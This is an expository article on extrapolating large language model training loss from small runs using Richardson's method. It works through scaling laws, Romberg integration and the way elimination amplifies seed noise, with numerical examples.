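# Extrapolating frontier training loss from small runs with Richardson's method, and where its assumptions fail

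## Training loss, compute and the forecasting problem

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Developers train the network by adjusting its internal numbers so that these probabilities fit a very large body of writing, and they measure the fit by the training loss. The loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers use more computation, so they can train a few small models, extend the curve, and forecast the loss of a model far too expensive to train as an experiment.

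Numerical analysts use Richardson's method to extrapolate from several rough approximations of a quantity, made at different resolutions, by combining them so that the largest errors cancel. For language models, the approximations would be the losses of small training runs, the amount of computation would correspond to resolution, and the quantity would be the loss of a much larger run. Nobody appears to have published work applying the method, under that name, to the loss of frontier models (the largest and most capable of their time). But the usual practice of fitting "scaling laws" to small runs rests on closely related assumptions, and it supplies most of the evidence.

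### Loss in nats

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to 1. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next. For example, if the text "The capital of France is" is followed by the token "Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 at that position, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. A model's overall loss is the average over many tokens, measured in nats (a base-2 logarithm would give bits).

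Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a uniform guess would have a loss of ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8 nats per token. Some authors prefer perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, the same as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats loss and perplexity as equivalent.

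"Training loss" here means the loss at the end of a run on held-out text from the same distribution as the training text. Some studies instead use the smoothed loss on the training text, which is an unbiased estimate of the same quantity as long as the model never sees a token twice. Training loss here covers only pretraining on text, the first stage of a modern model's training, and not the reinforcement learning that follows. Its value also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so a forecast makes sense only among runs that share a tokenizer and a test set.

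### Parameters, tokens and compute

Three numbers describe the size of a run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. D is the number of training tokens. C, the compute, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOP. For a dense model, one that uses every parameter on every token, a simple rule connects them:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues count about six operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, adding four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

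The 6ND rule omits some operations, chiefly those in attention that grow with context length. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in full for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. They judged the differences too small to matter. That seems right for loss forecasts too, since a 10% error in C changes the loss by less than 1% under the law they fitted. But the discrepancy varies with model size, so it will not average out over a series of runs.

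### Two scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in a resource multiplies the loss by the same factor. Their formulas had no floor, so the loss would approach zero given enough compute, but they noted that the curve must flatten before then.

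It must flatten because text is not fully predictable. "Her favourite colour is" has several reasonable continuations, and no amount of training reveals which one the writer picked. Later work therefore adds a constant:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which the fitted curve approaches as model size and data grow without limit. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute C grows. On logarithmic axes, the reducible loss is a straight line with slope −α, while the total loss flattens towards E.

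Hoffmann and colleagues kept model size and data apart. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

People often call this the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the same group trained to test its conclusions. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of natural text. The second term is the extra loss that a network with only N parameters would have even after perfect training. The third is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trace the formula to work by Rosenfeld and others in 2020 and credit Hoffmann's group with making it popular.

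In practice E is a fitted number, because nobody has independently measured the entropy of natural text as precisely as a forecast would need. But a lower E with a smaller exponent can give nearly the same curve over the range of the data.

### Why the best split leaves a single power

A developer with a fixed budget can buy a large model with a short training run or a small model with a long one. Because D = C/(6N), the loss at fixed compute depends on N alone:

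L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

The middle term falls as N grows and the last one rises. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the balance point:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

At the optimum, then, the model-size term and the data term stand in the fixed ratio β to α, whatever the budget. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which leaves the number of tokens to grow as C^(α/(α+β)). Now put these back into the loss. N^(−α) becomes C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and D^(−β) becomes exactly the same power. Two terms that shrink at the same rate add up to one, so

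L(C) = E + constant × C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The literature uses A and α in both laws, but with different meanings. The α of the one-variable law is the compute-optimal exponent, which equals αβ/(α+β) in the notation of the two-variable law and is always smaller than either α or β. With the values Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, it is about 0.154. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives a formula by which halving the reducible loss requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.154), or roughly 90.

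A common rule of thumb puts the optimum at about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and that many developers deliberately train small models far past it because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. A single power law can still hold when runs depart from the optimum in this way. If every run uses, say, half the optimal number of parameters and twice the optimal number of tokens, only the constant multiplying the power changes.

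If tokens per parameter are held fixed, N and D both grow as the square root of C, and the reducible loss is a sum of two powers, C^(−α/2) and C^(−β/2), unless α and β are equal. The two powers are hard to tell apart when α and β are close, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that the fitted exponents are approximately equal. Richardson's method may still be sensitive to the difference because it relies on cancelling one exact power at a time.

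### Why developers forecast, and how

Hoffmann and colleagues studied the curve because a developer can typically afford to train a model of the largest size only once, and so has to choose its size, data and other settings beforehand. Developers also use forecasts to compare designs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) describes developers who fit one curve per candidate architecture or data mixture and build only the candidate predicted to perform better at full scale.

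Small runs are cheap by comparison, and the gap is wider than the parameter counts suggest. When parameters and tokens grow together, compute grows as the square of model size. By Lourie and colleagues' reckoning, one run with a billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million, or 65,536 at 4 million. (Cheap one at a time, anyway. They also point out that experiments, taken together, now cost developers more than the final training run does.)

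In late 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining loss over time and proposed using loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development. Developers would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A developer under such a limit would presumably want to predict a run's final loss before starting it.

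The developer usually starts by training small members of a model family, which is a set of models that share an architecture and training distribution and differ only in their number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and records their final losses. If the experiments also vary settings such as the learning rate, the developer keeps the lowest loss for each combination of N and D, as *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) does. The developer then fits a formula to these losses. Choshen and colleagues chose the five constants of the two-variable law to minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and measured loss. Hoffmann and colleagues used a criterion that gives outliers less weight, and repeated the search from many starting points in case it stopped at a poor local solution. To forecast the target run's loss, the developer puts its N and D into the fitted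 formula.

The one-variable law has three constants instead of five and needs only the best runs at each level of compute. The two-variable law requires well-tuned runs over a grid of model sizes and token counts, but it can describe a target that is not compute-optimal.

A developer should test the fitted curve before trusting it, by leaving out the largest of the small runs and predicting them from the rest. Zhao and Ren recommend this test, along with repeating runs from different random starting points. An accurate forecast over a small increase in compute is weak evidence that the curve will be accurate over a large one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that forecasts from the Chinchilla law got worse as the gap in compute widened.

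### A few small runs and a distant target

A good fit to small runs is weak evidence that an extrapolation is accurate, as a worked example shows. Suppose the Chinchilla law were exactly true with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, and the exponents above), and someone used compute-optimal models trained at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP to predict the loss at 10^24. The extrapolation ratio, the compute of the target run divided by that of the largest small run, is 1,000. The middle column of the table gives the true losses. The right-hand column gives the losses from a 2020-type curve, a pure power law with no floor, drawn through the first and third small runs.

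| Compute (FLOP) | Loss with floor (nats) | Loss without floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 10^20 | 2.60 | 2.64 |
| 10^21 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 10^24 (target) | 1.91 | 1.60 |

Over the small runs, the two curves differ by at most 0.04 nats, or 1.4%. Choshen and colleagues cite differences of up to 3.5% between runs of the same architecture from different random starts, so one run per scale could easily fail to distinguish the curves. At the target they are 0.31 nats apart, and the curve without a floor has dropped below the other curve's floor.

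Expressing a forecast's error as a percentage of total loss also makes the error look smaller. Of the 1.91 nats at the target, 1.69 are irreducible, so a 1% error in total loss is an error of nearly 9% in the part that more compute can reduce.

Repeating the small runs would reduce the noise but would not identify which family of curves to extend. A few small runs can determine the loss at thousands of times more compute only if four conditions hold. First, the developer must know the exponents or be able to determine them from the small runs. Second, the reducible loss must be a sum of powers of compute, with a leading term that shrinks slowest and dominates at large scale, plus correction terms that shrink faster. Third, all the runs, including the target, must follow one training recipe, with the same rules for setting architecture, data mixture, learning rate, batch size and schedule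 at each scale. Fourth, whatever limits the loss in the small runs must also be what limits it in the large one.

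## How Richardson's method cancels leading error terms

Draw a regular polygon with n sides inside a circle of radius 1. Half its perimeter is n·sin(π/n), which approaches π as n grows. The hexagon gives exactly 3, and the 12-sided polygon gives 3.1058. Now multiply the 12-sided value by 4, subtract the hexagon's value, and divide by 3:

(4 × 3.1058 − 3)/3 = 3.1411

The error is now 0.0005, against 0.036 for the 12-sided polygon. A single polygon would need more than 100 sides to do as well.

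The 4 and the 3 come from the way the error shrinks. Hauser (2019), in *Numerical Analysis*, expands the half-perimeter as a series:

n·sin(π/n) = π − π³/(6n²) + π⁵/(120n⁴) − …

Doubling n divides the 1/n² error term by 4. Four times the 12-sided polygon's value therefore contains the same 1/n² error as the hexagon's value, and subtracting the hexagon's value cancels it. The π terms combine to 4π − π = 3π, so we divide the result by 3. The calculation doesn't use the coefficient π³/6, which we couldn't compute without already knowing π.

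### The rule and its proof

Let A(h) be an approximation computed at resolution h, where a smaller h is finer, and let A\* be the exact answer. For the polygons, h is 1/n. Suppose that

A(h) = A\* + a·h^p + O(h^q), with q > p

The exponent p is known, and the coefficient a is an unknown constant. O(h^q) stands for a remainder that stays below some fixed multiple of h^q once h is small. At a resolution r times finer,

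A(h/r) = A\* + a·h^p/r^p + O(h^q)

Multiply this line by r^p, so that both lines contain exactly a·h^p, and subtract:

r^p·A(h/r) − A(h) = (r^p − 1)·A\* + O(h^q)

Dividing by r^p − 1 gives Richardson's formula:

[r^p·A(h/r) − A(h)]/(r^p − 1) = A\* + O(h^q)

The formula is easier to remember as the finer value plus 1/(r^p − 1) times the difference between the two values (finer minus coarser). With p = 2 and r = 2, this adds a third of the difference.

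Christiaan Huygens was adding that third in 1654, without a series for the sine. As Brezinski explains in *Some pioneers of extrapolation methods*, each doubling of the number of sides adds more than a quarter of the area that the previous doubling added, so all later doublings together add more than 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 of it. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British applied mathematician, proposed the general procedure in a 1911 paper on the stresses in a masonry dam, among other things. He returned to it in 1927 under the name "deferred approach to the limit". By then he thought the earlier theory too brief and vague, and he relied on many worked examples to confirm that the error contained only even powers of h. Scaling laws today likewise have a good deal of numerical support but no general proof.

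### Repeating the elimination

One elimination leaves the next error term in place. If that term is b·h^q, the combination turns it into

b·h^q × (r^(p−q) − 1)/(r^p − 1)

The fraction does not depend on h, so the coefficient changes but the exponent does not, and one can apply the same rule again with q in place of p. For the polygons the fraction is −1/4, and the predicted and actual remaining errors in the value 3.1411 are both −0.00049.

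A third polygon allows a second elimination. With 24 sides the half-perimeter is 3.1326, and combining it with the 12-sided value gives 3.14156. The two improved values, 3.14110 and 3.14156, differ from π mainly by a multiple of 1/n⁴, which falls by a factor of 16 each time n doubles. Taking 16 times the finer value, subtracting the coarser and dividing by 15 gives 3.1415925, an error of about 2 × 10^−7. A single polygon would need about 5,000 sides to be as accurate.

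The standard use of repeated elimination is Romberg integration, which Werner Romberg published in 1955. It starts from the trapezoidal rule, a crude way to find the area under a curve: cut the interval into strips of equal width h, replace the curve in each strip by a straight line, and add up the trapezoids. Halve h several times and write the results in a column. Each further column then eliminates one more even power of h:

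R(j,k) = [4^k·R(j,k−1) − R(j−1,k−1)]/(4^k − 1)

Here j counts the halvings and k the eliminations. Virginia Tech's *Richardson extrapolation*, a set of lecture notes, works this through for the area under sin x between 0 and π, which is exactly 2. Its first four rows are:

| Strips | Trapezoidal rule | One elimination | Two eliminations | Three eliminations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000 | | | |
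| 2 | 1.570796 | 2.094395 | | |
| 4 | 1.896119 | 2.004560 | 1.998571 | |
| 8 | 1.974232 | 2.000269 | 1.999983 | 2.000006 |

Only the trapezoidal column costs real work, and even there each row can reuse the points of the row above. Everything to its right is arithmetic on numbers already in hand. The bottom-right entry uses nine values of sin x and is off by 0.0000055. The trapezoidal rule alone would need over 500 strips for that accuracy. (Some of the columns are old acquaintances. One elimination reproduces Simpson's rule and two reproduce Boole's rule, as *Extrapolation methods* shows.)

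The resolutions do not have to be evenly spaced. With m + 1 approximations at resolutions h₀, …, h_m, and error exponents p₁, …, p_m, one looks for weights that sum to 1 and satisfy

w₀·h₀^p + w₁·h₁^p + … + w_m·h_m^p = 0

for each of the m exponents. This is a system of m + 1 linear equations in m + 1 unknowns. The weighted sum of the approximations then keeps A\* and loses the m error terms. The triangular table is a convenient way of solving the system when the spacing is even.

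### Why the trapezoidal error is a sum of powers

Everything above assumed that the error had the right form. This can be proved for the trapezoidal rule, but the usual textbook error estimate is not enough to prove it. That estimate gives the error as (b − a)·h²·f″(ξ)/12, where a and b are the ends of the interval and ξ is an unknown point between them. Rutgers' *Math 373 Lecture Notes* point out that ξ may depend on h. f″(ξ) may then change with h too, so the estimate does not show that the coefficient of h² is constant, which the cancellation requires.

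The Euler–Maclaurin formula settles the matter. Consider one strip with midpoint m. Integration by parts shows that the trapezoid's error on this strip equals the integral of (x − m)·f′(x). A second integration by parts, with a suitable constant of integration, turns this into h²/12 times the change in f′ across the strip, plus a remainder of higher order. Now add up the strips. The slope at each interior boundary enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the slopes at the two ends survive. Further integrations by parts give the later terms in the same way, and the odd powers drop out by symmetry about the midpoint:

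T(h) = ∫f dx + (h²/12)·[f′(b) − f′(a)] − (h⁴/720)·[f‴(b) − f‴(a)] + …

The coefficients depend only on derivatives at a and b, so they don't change with h. For sin x the slopes at the ends are 1 and −1, so the leading error should be −h²/6. With eight strips that is −0.0257, close to the −0.0258 in the table.

The integrand must be smooth for the formula to hold. To carry the expansion as far as h^p, the version in *PVTSI^(m)* (2021) requires p − 1 continuous derivatives and an integrable p-th derivative on the whole interval, including the endpoints.

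### The conditions

The proof and the examples together give four conditions:

1. An expansion exists. The error is a sum of powers of h with constant coefficients, at least up to the last term that one wants to eliminate, plus a smaller remainder.
2. The exponents are known. They enter the weights through r^p. (If they are not known, one can estimate the leading one from three successive approximations, at some cost in reliability.)
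3. h is small enough for the leading term to dominate. In the table, halving h should divide the trapezoidal error by 4. The actual factors are 4.66, 4.13 and 4.03, so the expansion describes the coarsest pair of values only loosely.
4. The numbers are precise. The weights have opposite signs, and the result is a fairly small difference between larger quantities.

The approximations need to be precise because combining them can amplify their errors. If each of two approximations can be off by ε, their combination can be off by ε·(r^p + 1)/(r^p − 1). For r = 2, this is 1.7ε when p = 2, 3ε when p = 1, and 5.8ε when p = 1/2. Even when p = 2, rounding the 12-sided polygon's half-perimeter to 3.11 changes the extrapolated value from 3.1411 to 3.1467, which is ten times further from π. Further eliminations amplify the error again. Probabilistic versions of the method attach an error bar to the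 extrapolated value.

Making h smaller does not always improve precision either. Virginia Tech's notes estimate the slope of e^x at x = 1 from the ratio [e^(1+h) − e]/h. At h = 1/512 the estimate is off by 0.0027, while applying four eliminations to the values from h = 1 to h = 1/16 gives an estimate that is off by 0.000005. As h shrinks further, the ratio subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and rounding stops the plain estimate from getting much closer than 10^−8. Those rounding errors carry over into the later columns of the table and affect them most.

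The error expansion can also exist but have no nonzero terms to cancel. If the integrand is periodic and the interval is one full period, the derivatives at the two ends are equal, so every error term in the Euler–Maclaurin formula vanishes. Hauser's example is the circumference of an ellipse with semiaxes 1 and 1/4, which is 4.2892. The trapezoidal rule gives 4.2533 with 8 strips and 4.2878 with 16. Applying the usual Richardson formula to these two values gives 4.2993, with an error seven times that of the 16-strip value.

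### A square root at the endpoint

The area under √x between 0 and 1 is 2/3. The slope of √x is infinite at 0, so the classical Euler–Maclaurin formula does not apply. The trapezoidal rule with 16 strips gives 0.66358, an error of 0.0031. Romberg's table, built from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 strips, gives 0.66559 after four eliminations, which reduces the error to 0.0011, about a third of the trapezoidal error. For sin x, three eliminations reduced the error by a factor of several thousand.

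The weights are based on the wrong exponents for this integrand. It behaves like x^(1/2) near 0, so the leading error term is in h^(3/2), not h². The weights that cancel h² remove only about 61% of the h^(3/2) term. The weights for h⁴ then remove 12% of what is left, and those for h⁶ remove 3%. Each column still converges to the right answer as h shrinks, but no faster than the trapezoidal rule.

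The method works again with the right exponents. The first step eliminates the h^(3/2) term, using 2^(3/2) ≈ 2.83 where the usual formula has 4, and the second eliminates the h² term. The trapezoidal values for 4, 8 and 16 strips then give 0.6666664, an error of about 2 × 10^−7. Romberg's table used the same values and two more, and its error was several thousand times larger.

Here the exponents come from theory. *PVTSI^(m)* credits Navot with extending the Euler–Maclaurin formula to integrands of the form (x − a)^α·g(x), where g is smooth and α > −1. *Unified Compact Numerical Quadrature Formulas for Hadamard Finite Parts of Singular Integrals* (2021) states a more general theorem by Sidi for integrands that behave like sums of arbitrary powers near either end. A power γ in the integrand typically produces a power γ + 1 in the error. *A Complete Convergence and Stability Theory for a Generalized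 Richardson Extrapolation Process* (2023) describes a generalised Romberg integration for such cases and for logarithmic singularities.

Someone with only the trapezoidal values, and no formula for the integrand, would have found the problem harder to notice. The values rise steadily, the gaps between them shrink, and Romberg's table improves on every one of them. The only sign of trouble is that the gaps shrink by a factor of about 2.7 each time, when the factor should be 4.

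### Iterations and penalties in machine learning

Bach (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Richardson Extrapolation in Machine Learning*, applied the method to fitting models, though not to forecasting a larger model's loss. Bach extrapolated the vector of fitted parameters and used two quantities as the resolution: the number of steps k that an algorithm has taken, and the strength λ of a penalty.

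The biggest gain came with averaged gradient descent, which moves the parameters downhill step by step and averages all the positions along the way to reduce sensitivity to noise. This average still includes the poor early positions. Under Bach's assumptions (a smooth convex objective with a single, well-curved minimum), the differences between the positions and the optimum add up to a fixed vector Δ, so the average after k steps is off by Δ/k, plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially. Because the Δ/k term has a known exponent and a constant coefficient, taking twice the average after k steps and subtracting the average after k/2 steps removes it. The excess of the objective over its minimum, which had been falling as 1/k², then falls exponentially until it reaches the level of the noise. This combination is the average of the most recent half of the positions, which practitioners already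 used under the name tail-averaging.

Richardson's method did not improve accelerated gradient descent, Nesterov's faster variant of gradient descent. Accelerated gradient descent also has a guaranteed rate of 1/k² for its excess, but its positions oscillate around the optimum, so the errors after k and k/2 steps may point in different directions.

Extrapolation helped the Frank–Wolfe algorithm with only one of two step sizes. This algorithm minimises a function over a region with flat faces, and each step moves part of the way towards a corner. When step k covers 1/k of the distance, the leading error is again a fixed vector divided by k, and extrapolation improves the excess from 1/k to 1/k². When the step covers 2/(k + 1) of the distance, the excess already falls as 1/k² and extrapolation adds nothing. A second elimination would not help with either step size, because the remaining error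 comes from the algorithm's zigzag between corners.

Penalties behaved more like the textbook cases. Ridge regression adds a penalty of strength λ on large coefficients, which steadies the fit but biases it. Subtracting the solution at 2λ from twice the solution at λ cancels the part of the bias proportional to λ. On simulated data with 200 observations in 40 dimensions, this lowered the smallest achievable error, and cancelling more terms lowered it further, with diminishing returns. Bach found a similar benefit when a penalty smooths the corners of an objective. The Sinkhorn algorithm, which computes optimal transport plans, was an exception because its bias vanishes exponentially as the penalty shrinks, leaving no power of λ to cancel, much as with the ellipse.

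Bach notes that a misguided extrapolation does limited damage, because with weights of 2 and −1 the combined error is at most twice the error at k steps plus the error at k/2 steps. Those weights depend on the exponent being 1. With an exponent of 0.1 and a doubling of resolution, the weights would be about 15 and −14, and the bound would rise to about 15 times the error at k steps plus 14 times the error at k/2 steps.

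Averaged and accelerated gradient descent can both have an excess loss that falls as 1/k², but extrapolation greatly improves the former and doesn't help the latter. Bach explains that a convergence rate "is not enough", because the error must also approach zero from a specific direction. The same is true of single numbers. Suppose an approximation is never off by more than h², and its error is +1 at h = 1 and −1/4 at h = 1/2. Both errors satisfy the bound, but Richardson's formula with p = 2 gives an error of −2/3, nearly three times as large as the error at h = 1/2.

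No formula can avoid this problem in general. Brezinski cites a proof that no single procedure can speed up the convergence of every convergent sequence, or even of every convergent sequence that decreases at every step. Knowing only that training loss falls each time compute increases is therefore not enough to guarantee that a given procedure will speed up its convergence.

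## Applying the method to training loss

To apply Richardson's method to language models, we can define the resolution h as 1/C, so that a run with more compute counts as finer. The law L(C) = E + A·C^(−α) then has the form the method requires, with a single error term A·h^α. But h = 0 means infinite compute, so the standard formula estimates the irreducible loss E. A developer about to train a model with 10^25 FLOP wants to know the loss at that compute, which may still be well above E.

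### A formula for a finite target

Suppose two small runs end with losses L₁ and L₂, and the run with loss L₂ used r times as much compute. Under the one-term law, the smaller run's reducible loss is r^α times the larger run's. Writing R for the larger run's reducible loss,

L₁ − L₂ = (r^α − 1)·R

The target run uses k times the compute of the larger small run, where k is the extrapolation ratio. Its reducible loss is therefore k^(−α)·R, and

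L₂ − L_target = (1 − k^(−α))·R

Dividing one equation by the other removes R:

L_target = L₂ − w·(L₁ − L₂), with w = (1 − k^(−α))/(r^α − 1)

The forecaster needs to know α but not E or A. As k goes to infinity, w approaches 1/(r^α − 1), and the formula becomes Richardson's.

For a worked example, take the law

L(C) = 1.8 + 1.2·(C/10^19)^(−1/6)

The example is invented, and the numbers derived from it are calculated, not measured. Its exponent is 1/6, which some theories predict exactly and which is close to the 0.154 that follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. Small runs at 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP have losses of 3.000, 2.618 and 2.357 nats, and a target run at 10^25 FLOP has a loss of 1.920 nats.

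The forecast needs only the runs at 10^20 and 10^21. Here r = 10 and k = 10,000, so r^α = 1.468, k^(−α) = 0.215 and w = 0.785/0.468 = 1.677. The loss fell by 0.2606 nats between the two runs, so the formula predicts a further fall of 1.677 × 0.2606 = 0.437, to 1.920. This forecast is exact because the law has one error term and the forecaster knows its exponent. With the standard weight, 1/0.468 = 2.138, the same two runs give the floor, 1.800.

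### Adding a correction term

Adding a faster-shrinking term, 0.3·(C/10^19)^(−1/3), to the law changes the small runs' losses to 3.300, 2.757 and 2.422, and the target's to 1.923. The new term contributes only 0.003 nats at the target, but one elimination on the runs at 10^20 and 10^21 now gives 1.859, which is 0.064 too low. Actually reaching a loss of 1.859 would take about 70 times the target's compute.

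The error comes from the small runs, where the correction term falls by 0.075 nats between 10^20 and 10^21. The formula treats this fall as part of the leading term's, so it multiplies the 0.075 by 1.677 and predicts a further fall of 0.125. The correction term falls by only another 0.062 before the target.

A second elimination removes the error, using the run at 10^19 as well. In Romberg's table each further column has a fixed multiplier, but that shortcut works only when the target is the limit. For a finite target, one solves the general equations for the weights, with the target's powers on the right-hand side in place of zero:

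w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

w₁·C₁^(−1/6) + w₂·C₂^(−1/6) + w₃·C₃^(−1/6) = C_target^(−1/6)

w₁·C₁^(−1/3) + w₂·C₂^(−1/3) + w₃·C₃^(−1/3) = C_target^(−1/3)

The solution gives weights of 1.240, −4.736 and 4.497, in order of increasing compute. Applying them to the three losses gives 1.923, which is again exact.

Substituting x = (C/10^19)^(−1/6) makes the equations easier to picture. The loss is then a parabola, 1.8 + 1.2x + 0.3x², and the small runs are at x = 1, 0.68 and 0.46. One elimination is equivalent to extending a straight line through two of the points to the target, x = 0.1, and two eliminations are equivalent to extending the parabola through all three.

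### The price in noise

Two runs with the same settings rarely end at the same loss, because the random seed changes the initial parameters, the order of the training text, or both. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation across seeds of 0.0027 nats for a 50-million-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports 0.0033 nats over five runs of a 5.5-million-parameter model with a fixed data order. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports standard deviations of up to 0.016 nats for several architectures at 58 and 134 million parameters, with three seeds each. All of these are well below the seed differences of up to 3.5% that Choshen and colleagues cite, which would be about 0.08 nats in the example.

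Elimination amplifies this noise, as it does rounding errors. The weights must sum to 1, so if none were negative, the weighted average could not be lower than the lowest loss among the small runs. The target has less reducible loss than any of those runs, so at least one weight must be negative, and the absolute values of the weights sum to more than 1. Scavino Alfaro (2026), in *A finite-shot mean-squared-error boundary for Richardson zero-noise extrapolation*, uses this argument to prove that the method raises the variance of quantum-computer measurements when experimenters run a circuit at several deliberately raised noise levels and extrapolate to zero noise.

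If the losses have independent errors of equal size, the forecast's error is that size multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For one elimination this factor is √[(1 + w)² + w²], or 3.2 in the example. For two it is 6.6. The table gives the factors for nearer and farther targets, using the runs at 10^20 and 10^21 for one elimination and all three runs for two.

| Target compute (FLOP) | Noise factor, one elimination | Noise factor, two eliminations |
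|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 10^25 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| Infinite (the floor) | 3.8 | 9.1 |

With seed noise of 0.0027 nats, the forecast at 10^25 has a standard error of 0.009 nats after one elimination and 0.018 after two. The curve is nearly flat at that scale, so a difference of 0.018 nats corresponds to more than a factor of two in compute. With seed noise of 0.016 nats, the standard errors rise to 0.05 and 0.11, and the second is nearly as large as the target's entire reducible loss of 0.12 nats.

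Extrapolating the trapezoidal rule from a step and half that step has a noise factor of only 1.4, because halving the step divides the error by 4. Ten times the compute divides the leading term of the loss by only 1.47, so the difference between the two runs' losses is small compared with the remaining drop to the target. If the exponent were 1/2, one elimination with the same runs and target would have a noise factor of 1.5. With the actual exponent of 1/6, dividing the leading term by 4 takes 4^6 = 4,096 times the compute.

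Spacing the runs more widely reduces noise amplification. One elimination using the runs at 10^19 and 10^21, skipping the middle one, amplifies noise by a factor of 1.8. But the correction term is larger at 10^19, so the error from ignoring it grows from 0.064 to 0.098 nats.

Scavino Alfaro compares the squared bias removed with the variance added, and the same comparison can be used to decide whether a second elimination is worthwhile. The second elimination removes a bias of 0.064 nats and raises the variance from 10 to 44 times that of a single run, so it lowers the mean squared error when the seed noise is below about 0.011 nats. With seed noise of 0.0027 nats, it reduces the typical error from 0.064 to 0.018 nats. With seed noise of 0.016 nats, it increases the typical error from 0.08 to 0.11 nats. A forecaster can measure the noise by repeating runs, but the size of the correction term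 is harder to know in advance.

Repeating runs also reduces the noise. Averaging 44 repeats at each of the three sizes would bring the error after two eliminations down to that of a single run. This would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half a percent of the target run's compute. Repeats help most at the sizes with large weights. When all measurements take the same resources, Scavino Alfaro recommends making the number of repeats proportional to the absolute weight times the noise. Dividing by the square root of each run's compute adapts this rule to training runs. It gives about 76 repeats at 10^19 FLOP, 92 at 10^20 and 28 at 10^21, which would achieve the same error with about three-quarters of the compute.

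This assumes that the runs' errors are independent. If every run's loss is off by the same amount, say because the test set is slightly too easy, the forecast is off by that amount too, since the weights sum to 1. People who simulate random processes use this property to reduce noise. *Multi-step Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* considers a case with weights 2 and −1, where independent noise raises the variance by a factor of 2² + 1² = 5, and recommends using the same random inputs for both simulations. Models of different sizes can share a data order but not their initial parameters, so it is unclear how much of the noise a shared seed would cancel.

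Errors in the inputs can also reinforce one another. In *Extrapolating from Regularised Solutions for Solving Ill-Conditioned Linear Systems in Machine Learning*, Hegde, Cockayne and Oates (2026) study linear systems that a computer can solve reliably only after a small change to the matrix, and extrapolate to the solution for the unchanged matrix. They show that the total error is at most the error that extrapolation would leave with exact inputs, plus the largest input error times the sum of the absolute weights. In the running example, the absolute weights sum to 4.4 for one elimination and 10.5 for two. This is the relevant bound for systematic errors, such as those caused by a learning rate that suits some model sizes better than others. Averaging repeated runs does not reduce these errors.

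### Fitting many runs instead

Most scaling-law studies have more runs than unknown constants and fit a curve by least squares. When the exponents are fixed in advance, a least-squares forecast, like a forecast from elimination, is a weighted sum of the measured losses. In both methods, the weights sum to 1 and reproduce each power in the formula exactly. With as many runs as terms, only one set of weights meets these conditions, so the two methods give the same forecast. With more runs than terms, many sets do, and least squares uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. This minimises the noise in the forecast when the noise in each run is independent and equal in size.

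The table compares four ways of combining the three small runs. The last column shows the forecast error that the correction term causes when the losses have no noise.

| Method | Weights at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 | Noise factor | Error from correction term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One elimination, two largest runs | 0, −1.68, 2.68 | 3.2 | −0.064 |
| One elimination, smallest and largest runs | −0.68, 0, 1.68 | 1.8 | −0.098 |
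| Least squares with the leading term only | −0.87, 0.48, 1.40 | 1.7 | −0.108 |
| Two eliminations | 1.24, −4.74, 4.50 | 6.6 | 0 |

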